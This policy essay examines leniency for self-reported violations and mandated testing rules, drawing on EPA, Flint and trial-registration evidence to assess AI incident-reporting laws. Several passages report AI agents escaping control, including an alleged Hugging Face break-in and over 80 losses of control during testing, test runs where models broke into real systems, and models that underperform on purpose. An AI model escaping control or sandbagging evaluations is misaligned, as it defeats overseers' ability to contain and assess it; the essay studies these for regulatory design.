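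The time limit starts when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. It was originally ten days. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, 53 of the first 274 disclosures arrived late, and about half of those met every other condition. EPA extended the limit to 21 days in 2000. A short deadline can therefore deny leniency to firms that try to report their violations.

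The second condition would cause trouble where the law requires firms to search for problems. For example, if an AI law required developers to test their models and copied the Audit Policy word for word, developers would lose the discount for everything the required tests revealed. The law would need to extend leniency to those problems too, perhaps with a smaller discount than for problems found voluntarily.

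Because EPA can still collect the economic benefit, the discount is worth much more for some violations than for others. Pfaff and colleagues worked out when a firm should accept it. Let F be the total fine, x the share of it that reflects the violation's gravity, and p the chance that EPA finds the violation on its own. A firm that reports pays F(1 − x), and a firm that stays silent pays pF on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p, whatever the size of the fine. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, gravity must account for more than 90% of the fine.

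The telephone company GTE had failed to tell local fire departments and state agencies about batteries filled with sulphuric acid. Filing the forms would have cost little, so GTE had saved only $52,264 by not doing it. The gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. By the formula, GTE gained from reporting if it thought EPA had more than about a 2% chance of catching it. A factory that has put off buying expensive pollution equipment has saved far more, and may find the same offer worthless.

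### What firms chose to disclose

EPA cited the number of disclosures as evidence of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. To study what these organisations had disclosed, Pfaff and colleagues compared the Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with the cases that EPA had brought through ordinary enforcement.

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | EPA's ordinary cases |
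|---|---|---|
| Share that were reporting or record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 (agency proceedings); $527,236 (federal court) |

The difference in fines persisted among violations of the same law. Under the main hazardous-waste law, for example, the average fine was $468 for a disclosed violation and $20,537 for one in EPA's own proceedings. Disclosures of actual pollution were rare.

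EPA's ordinary cases are an imperfect benchmark because the agency chooses which violations to pursue, so they are not a random sample of everything firms do wrong. The policy's conditions also produce part of the difference, since they exclude violations that caused serious harm or were found through required monitoring. Pfaff and colleagues doubted that the monitoring exclusion explained much, because inspectors were still finding plenty of emissions violations that required monitoring had missed. They also raised the possibility that firms were disclosing small violations to distract EPA from large ones.

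A firm would gain from such a distraction only if inspectors left it alone afterwards. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In*, tested this using data on about 631,000 hazardous-waste facilities, 325 of which had disclosed a violation in 2001. On average, disclosure cut a facility's chance of being inspected in 2002 by four-fifths. For a typical facility with past violations, the estimated chance fell from 15.3% to less than 0.1%.

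Facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose, so simply comparing disclosers with other facilities would be misleading. To correct for this, Stafford used state laws that waive penalties for disclosed violations, assuming that these laws affect whether a facility discloses but not whether it is inspected. That assumption may be wrong, because *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment* (Stafford 2005) had found more inspections of large waste facilities in states with such laws. It is therefore uncertain how much disclosure reduces later inspections. But a regulator that rewards disclosure with fewer inspections should at least keep some inspections random, so that no firm can escape them by disclosing a paperwork violation.

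The threat of inspection also seems to prompt disclosure. In Stafford's 2007 study, facilities that had received more inspections over the previous five years were more likely to disclose. If enforcement weakens, firms may therefore conclude that staying silent has become safer, and the same penalty reduction would then prompt fewer reports. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, describe an internal EPA memo of December 2025 that puts compliance ahead of "aggressive enforcement".

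### Whether firms that disclose improve

A regulator might reasonably inspect disclosers less if disclosure were a sign that a firm had started to police itself. Toffel and Short tested this on sites covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched each site that disclosed with non-disclosing sites in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. This left 688 disclosers in a sample of 19,986 sites.

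The first version of the study, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), found that disclosers received 21% fewer inspections than the matched sites over the following years. Their inspections were also more than twice as likely as before to find no violation. This could mean that the sites had improved, or that inspectors had come to like them and were writing fewer citations.

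Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, therefore used a measure that did not depend on inspectors' opinions. They counted the abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, that companies must report to a national register. After disclosure, these releases fell by 20%, or about 0.35 a year at sites that had averaged 1.7. They fell by 23% at sites with clean records and by 7% at sites with recent violations, but the 7% fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

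These results are the best evidence that disclosure can identify firms worth trusting, and Toffel and Short (2011) concluded in the published version that the reduction in enforcement seemed warranted. But the results don't establish that leniency caused the improvement. A new plant manager might tighten maintenance and decide to disclose old violations in the same month, and matching on past records cannot detect that. The companies also reported their own release figures.

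The two studies differ on which firms inspectors reward. Stafford found that inspections fell most at sites with poor records, while Toffel and Short found no clear drop at such sites. They studied different laws and used different methods, so both could be right. Toffel and Short's results on releases suggest that inspectors should keep visiting sites with poor records whether or not those sites disclose.

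A leniency policy could also improve compliance at firms that never disclose anything, by encouraging them to audit and make repairs quietly. Stafford (2005) looked for this effect at about 9,500 large hazardous-waste facilities from 1992 to 2001, comparing them before and after the Audit Policy and across states with different laws. For a typical facility, the estimated chance of a violation fell from 21% to 18% once the federal policy was in force. But the policy had a statistically clear effect in only two of EPA's ten regions, and violations rose in one of the two.

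### Whether to keep audit reports out of court

Many states thought the Audit Policy did not go far enough. In 1993, Oregon passed the first law giving environmental audits a legal privilege, which kept the documents from courts and regulators. By August 2001, according to Pfaff and colleagues, 25 states had some form of audit privilege. Twenty of them also granted immunity from penalties for violations that firms disclosed and corrected, and Rhode Island granted immunity without the privilege.

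Supporters of privilege pointed to cases like the fines Coors faced after disclosing its ethanol emissions. A thorough audit produces a document that explains what went wrong and who knew. Prosecutors and anyone suing the company can use it to build a case. A firm that expects this may skip the audit or tell its engineers not to write anything down. Waiving the fine does not remove the fear, because the firm can still lose a lawsuit because of the document.

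Opponents mainly object that the audit report may be the only proof that a company knew it was harming people. If a court cannot see it, a family living next to the plant may lose a case it should win. A company could also hide awkward facts by putting them in an "audit", and judges would then have to spend time deciding which papers the privilege covered. EPA called the more generous state laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to withdraw those states' authority to run federal programmes. *Incentives for Self-Policing* restates EPA's own compromise, which is that it will not request voluntary audit reports in order to start an investigation.

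Stafford's 2007 study found more disclosures in states that waived penalties, but no clear increase in states that offered only privilege. In Stafford's 2005 study, privilege lowered the estimated chance of a violation at a typical facility from 18% to 15%. These findings suggest that privilege may encourage firms to look for problems and fix them, without encouraging firms to report them. This reading is tentative because states that pass such laws may differ from others in ways the studies did not account for.

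If it is right, privilege is a poor way to encourage incident reporting. The pump maker's patients would be safer, but other pump makers would not hear about the fault and the authority could not count it. A narrower rule would protect the firm's opinions about blame but leave test results, logs and dates open to regulators and courts. The firm could then discuss its mistakes frankly but could not hide the facts.

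### Two companies that hid what they knew

General Motors sold millions of small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2005 the company rejected a better part that would have cost about 90 cents a car. Federal prosecutors later said that by the spring of 2012 staff knew the switch could stop airbags from working. American carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. GM began recalling cars for the fault in February 2014, and eventually recalled about 2.6 million. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and paid about $595 million.

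On 16 May 2014 GM agreed to pay the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, $35 million for reporting a defect late. This was the legal maximum, equal to about two hours of the company's revenue. On 17 September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over concealing the defect and misleading customers. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM met its commitments, partly because it had cooperated once the defect became public. GM dismissed 15 employees, but prosecutors charged none of them.

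The difference between the two sums can determine whether a firm saves money by hiding a defect. Suppose a recall costs $100 million. If the only penalty for hiding the defect is $35 million, a firm that gets caught pays $135 million, so hiding it is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 74%. If the firm also risks paying a further $900 million, that threshold falls to about 10%. The example leaves out compensation to victims, which strengthens the case for reporting, and the possibility of delaying the recall for years, which weakens it. Congress raised the maximum fine from $35 million to $105 million in December 2015, which in this example lowers the threshold only from 74% to 49%.

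Cruise, which GM controlled, reported its October 2023 crash on time but left out that its driverless car had dragged the pedestrian. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had meant to let a video of the crash speak for itself in meetings with officials. Connection problems interrupted the video, and the staff did not mention the dragging. The penalties for the incomplete account came from three authorities:

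| Date | Authority | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors, for a false report | $500,000 |

These fines add up to about $2.1 million, for a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. The serious penalty came on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both safety and misrepresentation. Cruise halted driverless operations across the country, cut about a quarter of its staff, and lost GM's funding for robotaxis in December 2024. It's hard to say how much of this followed from the omission and how much from the crash, but a company that could lose its permit has more reason to be candid than one facing only fines of this size.

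The American AI laws rely on fines closer in size to Cruise's than to GM's. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, including failure to report an incident, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue for any developer subject to them. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. California's AI law requires no permit, so the state can't suspend one as it did to stop Cruise.

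### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, under the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

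The complaint also concerns what OpenAI disclosed afterwards. According to the state, OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of the full set of incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet tested these allegations.

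OpenAI had set out its position on disclosure before the suit, in the procedure it published in September. The company can use that procedure and its request for a wider reporting law to argue that it was moving towards openness and had legal and security reasons not to release everything at once. Security is a good reason to keep the details of a vulnerability off a public website, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a state investigator who can keep them confidential.

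The figure of 80 came from OpenAI and is now among the most damaging lines in the complaint. Other developers that expect the same question next year may decide not to keep a count. Companies that have not yet disclosed anything are the most likely to respond this way. Coors's experience raised a similar concern in the debate about environmental audits.

However, OpenAI would have had a weak claim to leniency for the break-in even under the Audit Policy. Hugging Face had already detected the attack and made it public, so OpenAI's disclosure was not independent. If the allegations are right, OpenAI also failed to cooperate and had a pattern of similar incidents. It has a better claim to leniency for the six further cases it published in September, since most had no obvious victim. Treating those cases like the break-in would discourage companies from disclosing events that nobody else would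 have found, which are the ones a regulator most wants to hear about.

It is harder to decide whether a developer that reports some incidents and hides others should get leniency for the ones it reports. Suppose a developer has had 80 incidents. Outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering each of ten of them, and a 5% chance of discovering each of the other 70. The penalty is 10 for an incident that outsiders discover and 1 for an incident that the developer reports. The authority can apply the lower penalty to every reported incident regardless of what the developer hides, or withdraw it from all of them if outsiders discover a hidden incident.

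| What the developer does | Average cost if leniency applies to each incident | Average cost if one hidden incident cancels all leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Reports only the ten likely to come out | 45 | About 132 |
| Reports all 80 | 80 | 80 |

Under the first rule, the developer discloses the incidents that would probably have come out anyway and hides the rest. Under the second, partial disclosure becomes the worst choice, because at least one of the 70 hidden incidents is almost certain to surface. This supports California's side of the argument. But the expected penalty for full disclosure is only 5 lower than for total silence. If the penalty for each reported incident rose from 1 to 1.1, the total for reporting all 80 would be 88, and the developer would report nothing. An authority that withdraws leniency from partial disclosers therefore has to keep the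 penalty for complete disclosure low.

It also has to announce the terms in advance. SB 53 sets no discount for a developer that comes forward, and a discount under that law alone would not have covered this suit, which rests on other laws. A developer in California therefore cannot work out what a full confession would cost. Following the chemical amnesty, the state could give developers a fixed period to report every loss of control on record, with a small penalty per incident and a cap on the total. Any incident left out would remain open to the full penalty. For the offer to be credible, the Attorney General would have to agree not to use the reported incidents to seek penalties under other laws. People who had been harmed would keep their right to sue.

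## Requiring firms to look, and fixing how they look

An amnesty does nothing for a developer that never looked for incidents. In the pump example, even full leniency could not make searching worthwhile when outsiders rarely found defects. A regulator can instead require firms to search. In food, medicine and company accounts, regulators have also set rules for how firms search, because a firm that chooses its own method can choose one that finds little.

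### What a search rule has to settle

"Test your pumps" becomes a process-control requirement once the rule settles five things:

- the method, and the smallest problem it can detect;
- where and when the firm takes its samples;
- who may stop a test or repeat it;
- what the firm writes down before it knows the result;
- which results it reports, including clean ones.

Suppose the pump maker tests 50 returned pumps a month. If one pump in 100 doubles the dose, the firm is almost certain to find a faulty one within a year. If only one in 1,000 does, the firm has a 55% chance of finding none all year. A year without finding a faulty pump is therefore strong evidence against the more common fault but only weak evidence against the rarer one, so the rule should require the firm to state which faults its test could have missed.

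The choice of sample matters because new pumps may pass a test that worn ones would fail. Rules on repeat tests are needed because a test can give the wrong result. If a test catches a faulty pump four times in five, a technician who is allowed to run it three times and keep the best result will pass almost half of the faulty pumps. Recording the serial numbers and the pass mark beforehand stops anyone from dropping a pump or changing the mark later. Firms must also report clean results, because an authority that receives only failures cannot tell whether a firm ran 600 clean tests or none.

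### One apple juice line

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is a food safety system that the company Pillsbury developed in the 1960s to supply NASA's astronauts. Testing finished food could not give NASA enough assurance that it was safe. If one bottle of juice in 1,000 contains dangerous bacteria, a company must open about 3,000 bottles to have a 95% chance of finding one. Under HACCP, companies instead take measurements at the production step that removes the danger. American juice makers have had to use HACCP since the early 2000s, after unpasteurised apple juice from the company Odwalla killed a child and made dozens of people ill in 1996.

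For a line that washes and presses apples, then heats, chills and bottles the juice, the company first lists the hazards, such as *E. coli* bacteria from manure on fallen apples. Heating is the critical control point for *E. coli* because no later step would kill it. Federal rules require a treatment that cuts the most resistant relevant microbe 100,000-fold. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), six seconds at 160°F (71°C) is enough for apple juice.

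An instrument records the temperature and the flow rate, which determines how long the juice stays hot. If the temperature drops, a valve can send the juice back for reheating. If underheated juice has already got through, staff follow a written plan. They set aside all juice processed since the last good reading, reheat or destroy it, and look for the cause. Staff must write down the actual readings as they take them, not just tick "normal". A trained person reviews the records within a week, and the company keeps them for at least a year.

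The law sets the required result and lets the company choose the equipment, so the FDA does not have to design a pasteuriser. The company keeps good readings on file as well as bad ones, but the FDA sees them only if an inspector asks. State inspectors control dairies more tightly, testing their pasteurising equipment and sealing its settings so that staff cannot change them without breaking a seal.

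The system depends heavily on which hazards the company lists. Mould on rotting apples produces a toxin called patulin, which heating does not destroy. A juice company that listed only bacteria could have perfect temperature charts and still sell juice with too much patulin. But the hazard analysis is a written record, so an inspector can at least see what the company left out.

### Declaring in advance what a trial will measure

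A drug trial may track deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 12 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to show a real effect. Researchers who can choose the main outcome after seeing the results can therefore often find something to report. Registration makes them name the main outcome beforehand in a public database. The main American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and leading medical journals began refusing unregistered trials in 2005.

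*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that a US government institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones were. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If their researchers had been free to present that as the main result, the rates of reported benefit in the two periods might have been similar.

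Kaplan and Irvin checked several rival explanations. New drugs would have shown less benefit if later trials had compared them with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made the results more favourable. Better-run trials should have made real benefits easier to detect. Journals prefer positive findings, but researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

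Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Because no trial in the earlier group had registered and every trial in the later group had, anything else that changed around 2000 fits the data equally well. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and companies may have had fewer good drugs to test. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before 2000, so many must have registered partway through. Very large trials often fail to show a significant benefit in any case. Of the 120 in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, compared with 57% in Kaplan and Irvin's earlier group and 8% in the later one.

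Comparisons of trials from the same period avoid some of these problems and suggest a smaller effect. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones, though only 35 of the trials were unregistered. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that among drug trials not registered in advance, the number of results jumps just past the 5% significance threshold, as it would if researchers were nudging or selecting results. In psychology, however, *Preregistration in practice* found no fewer positive results among preregistered studies than among similar studies that were not preregistered. Registration probably explains some, but not all, of the fall that Kaplan and Irvin found.

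Registration is most useful where the tester has a stake in the result. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own maker paid for the trial. Oostrom traced much of this difference to which results were published, and thought registration might help. But someone has to enforce the duty to register. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* reports that only 59% of trials had been registered in advance.

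### Company accounts and the material weakness

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers of listed American companies to assess their financial controls every year. These controls keep false figures out of the accounts. An example is a rule that a second person must approve large payments. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. The company must disclose any "material weakness", meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. Companies must therefore report a failed safeguard even if it has not yet done any harm, a duty that the AI laws mostly lack.

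Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. The weaknesses had existed when the companies filed their reports, but only about a third disclosed one then, and that share fell over the years. Weaknesses are easier to see in hindsight, so some of the other companies may not have known about theirs. But companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to disclose weaknesses, which ignorance alone would not explain.

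*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found no evidence that, after the corrections, companies that had kept quiet about a weakness were more likely to face penalties than those that had reported one. Those that had reported were more likely to face class-action lawsuits and to lose managers and auditors. They may have had worse problems to begin with. Another plausible reason is that a manager who has signed a report of a weakness cannot later claim not to have known of it. Under Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark, a firm that looked would instead pay less than one that did not.

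The section 404 search has a recognised method, a yearly schedule and, at larger companies, an outside check. But to decide whether to report, a company must judge whether the possibility of an error is "reasonable" and whether the error would be "material", and it has reasons to answer no. The decision is simpler for a juice maker, which only has to compare a temperature with 160°F.

### What the AI laws leave to the developer

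California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The statute does not set a threshold, test or sample size. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

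Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that because companies hold much of the expertise, the law trusts them to design their risk practices and gives government bodies the job of verifying their claims. How much those bodies can verify depends on what a company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

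The developer's framework also determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Gallagher describes one such dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the updated mode scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google at first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had done further safety tests.

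California requires no public report on a model that a developer uses only internally. The developer sends the state's emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Its framework must describe how it assesses this risk, but the law sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly it must do so. Arnold and Llerena warned that this gap gives companies an incentive to skip or weaken their assessments. They recommend minimum requirements and reports at regular intervals. METR argues that regular reports would also reduce the temptation to rush an assessment before a release.

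The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a higher minimum. Developers that sign it must fully assess a model before putting it on the market. They must use state-of-the-art tests, try to bring out the model's full abilities, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The code treats 20 business days as long enough for most tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code went far beyond what companies were then doing. The code is voluntary, though, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways.

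| What a search rule has to settle | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Method and smallest detectable problem | Developer chooses | Developer chooses, but must match the state of the art; no stated detection limit |
| Where and when to sample | Developer chooses | Full assessment before release; lighter tests at points the developer picks |
| Stopping and repeating tests | No rule | No limit; developers must budget for repeats |
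| Records made before the result | Published framework | Framework with measurable risk tiers |
| Reporting of results | Public summary | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test |

Signatories set their own risk tiers under the code and may revise them if they log the change and explain it. A developer could therefore change a tier after seeing a test result, but the AI Office would see the change. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and results for at least ten years after release.

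The code is weaker on internal use. The lighter tests that firms run during development do not have to meet its standards of rigour, and the full assessment is generally due only before release. A model like the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face break-in could run inside a company for months before anyone had to assess it fully.

### The complaint about OpenAI's missing assessments

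In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and that OpenAI promises in it to assign each new model a risk tier in each area. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the three. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not published an assessment of loss of control either. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law leaves it "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are," and that they then have to follow those rules.

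OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". The Midas Project answered that the older policy has no category for loss of control. OpenAI did publish tests of related behaviour in Astra's system card, the document that accompanies a release. In those tests, Astra took fewer potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls, than GPT-5.6 Sol.

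OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly supports both sides. OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", described most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and set no tiers for manipulation, so it could argue that it never promised a published tier for every category. But the framework also states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it did so for these models, California's law required it to publish a summary. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework. On the published evidence, the complaint about loss of control is stronger than the one about missing tiers. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI will not resolve the question because it is based on other laws.

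A similar dispute had arisen in February over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that the model's high cyber rating should have triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed it could not.

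A law that enforces companies' promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher, whose essay sets out the Midas Project's case, reports that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework for California just before the law took effect, while its more detailed policy stayed voluntary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said the original version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could force a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in to the pressure. Companies' own standards can also stop a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

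### What regulators could fix now

Those who would leave all this to developers usually argue that the technology changes too fast for anyone to write good tests into law. Gallagher attributes this view to the policy analyst Dean Ball, and accepts that policymakers should not write the technical standards. Her model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission writes the rules.

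But only one of the five things a search rule has to settle, the method, depends much on unsettled science. Researchers who register a trial can choose which outcome to study, but they must choose before they know the results. An AI authority could similarly require a developer to file a confidential plan before testing, naming the model version, the tests, the number of runs and the result that would move the model into a higher tier. The developer would log each run as it started and report every run, including any it abandoned. Because a model may misbehave in ways nobody planned for, the rule should also allow unplanned tests, as long as the developer labels them as unplanned.

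Developers should also have to state what their tests could have missed. When Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer would have a 4% chance of seeing at least one break-in in 1,000 runs, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. The true rate varies widely with the setting, and these break-ins happened because someone had connected a test to the internet by mistake. Five random samples, the minimum under the EU code, would have had about a one in 4,700 chance of including any of the six. Five samples can help the AI Office understand what a test involved, but it would have to use its power to ask for many more to look for rare failures.

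## Recognising a search designed to find nothing

Even when a rule sets the method, the sample and the records to be kept, the people who carry out the search may still prefer to find nothing. The pump maker could draw all fifty pumps from a hospital that had just bought new ones, or ask its lawyers to hold the test results. An inspector who read only the final report would conclude that the firm had met its obligation to search. Cases involving water, air, cosmetics and cars suggest that organisations reuse a few ways of avoiding a finding, and that each leaves signs an inspector can check for.

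### Choosing which samples count

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began drawing its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. The water was not treated to prevent corrosion, so lead from the pipes dissolved into it. Testing required by a federal rule should have detected the lead. Cities must test taps in the homes most at risk, such as those with lead pipes. If more than 10% of the samples contain over 15 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, the city must warn residents and treat the water, and may have to replace pipes. The rule also expresses this limit as a 90th percentile, the level that nine samples in ten do not exceed.

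The American Statistical Association's *Activity Handout*, an exercise for students, lists all 71 samples the city collected in the first half of 2015. Eight were above the limit, at 18, 20, 21, 22, 29, 42, 42 and 104 ppb. State officials then told the city to drop the 104 and the 20, which brought the city under the limit.

| Samples counted | Share above 15 ppb | 90th percentile, interpolated | 90th percentile, rounding up to a whole sample |
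|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 8 of 71 (11.3%) | 18.8 | 18 |
| One of the two dropped | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 15.5 | 13 |
| Both dropped | 6 of 69 (8.7%) | 12.2 | 13 |

Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) reported that dropping only one sample would have left the city over the limit, at 15.5 ppb. That figure was interpolated between two neighbouring samples. The federal rule instead multiplies the number of samples by 0.9 and uses the sample in that position. With 70 samples this is the 63rd, which contained 13 ppb. Seven of the 70 samples would have been over the limit, which is exactly 10%, and the rule requires action only above 10%. Under the rule's formula, dropping either of the two samples would therefore have been enough to bring the city within the limit. A regulator needs to specify the formula as well as the sample.

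The state had a reason for each deletion. The 104 reading came from a house with a water filter, and the 20 came from a business, although the rule covers only homes. But officials exclude filtered homes because a filter might make the reading too low, which is an odd reason to discard the highest of the 71 readings. The resident, LeeAnne Walters, said the filter had been disabled before the test. Nobody had checked the other 69 samples as strictly. Langkjær-Bain reports in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* that the city had claimed every home it tested had lead pipes, but officials later admitted they did not know which homes did.

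The most useful sign for an inspector is that officials excluded two samples after seeing the results, and that both exclusions helped the city pass. If they had picked two of the 71 samples at random, the chance that both were above the limit would have been about one in 89.

The deletions followed other choices that favoured low readings. With 39 results in and five days left, a state official emailed the city that it was over the limit and that he hoped the remaining samples would be below it. According to the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group that obtained the email through a records request, the last 30 homes all tested below the limit. Seven of those homes were on one road where the city had replaced the water main in 2007. The city retested only 13 of the 100 homes it had sampled in 2014, and none of those 13 had been above the limit then.

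Records requests exposed the altered sample by producing two versions of the city's report, a draft with 71 samples and a final one with 69. Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015) shows them side by side. An inspector without the draft could still have asked the laboratory how many bottles it received. Meanwhile, residents and Virginia Tech scientists ran their own survey, in which 45 of 271 samples exceeded the limit. Worried residents had volunteered, which may have raised the figure, but it would have been higher still if the researchers had been able to target homes with lead pipes.

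### Choosing when to look

American counties must keep fine particles in their air below federal limits. State and local governments run the monitors used to judge compliance. Many of these monitors sample the air only every sixth day because this saves money. EPA publishes the sampling dates before the year begins, so anyone who wants cleaner readings knows in advance which days count.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality on the days when monitors with a six-day schedule were on and off. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a small gap similar to the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been good. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, and the gap at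 a site ended when its monitor was retired, so it is hard to think of an innocent cause.

The study does not identify who was responsible. Cities were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to drive and pollute less, on days when a monitor was running. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and so may find it easier to cut back for a day. Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity to cut pollution only on monitored days. The EPA estimated in 1993 that it would cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. Unpredictable dates would also remove most of the opportunity, but they are harder to administer.

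An operator can also turn the monitor off. In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A nearby pollution monitor in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around the same time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether the same monitor tended to stop when officials expected bad air. Across 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014, its chance of collecting data fell by 28 percentage points on the day of the alert, from an average of 88%.

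Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors in the same way. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 68 monitors would look suspicious by chance. They therefore compared each monitor's record with what it would have shown if the alerts had fallen on random dates, and also corrected for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already breaking the federal limits were more likely to be among them.

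The EPA usually lets an air-quality monitor miss up to a quarter of its required readings, or about 90 days a year for one that runs daily. But one of the limits on particle pollution depends on roughly the seven worst days of the year. A government that can forecast those days could skip the readings on all of them and stay well within the allowance.

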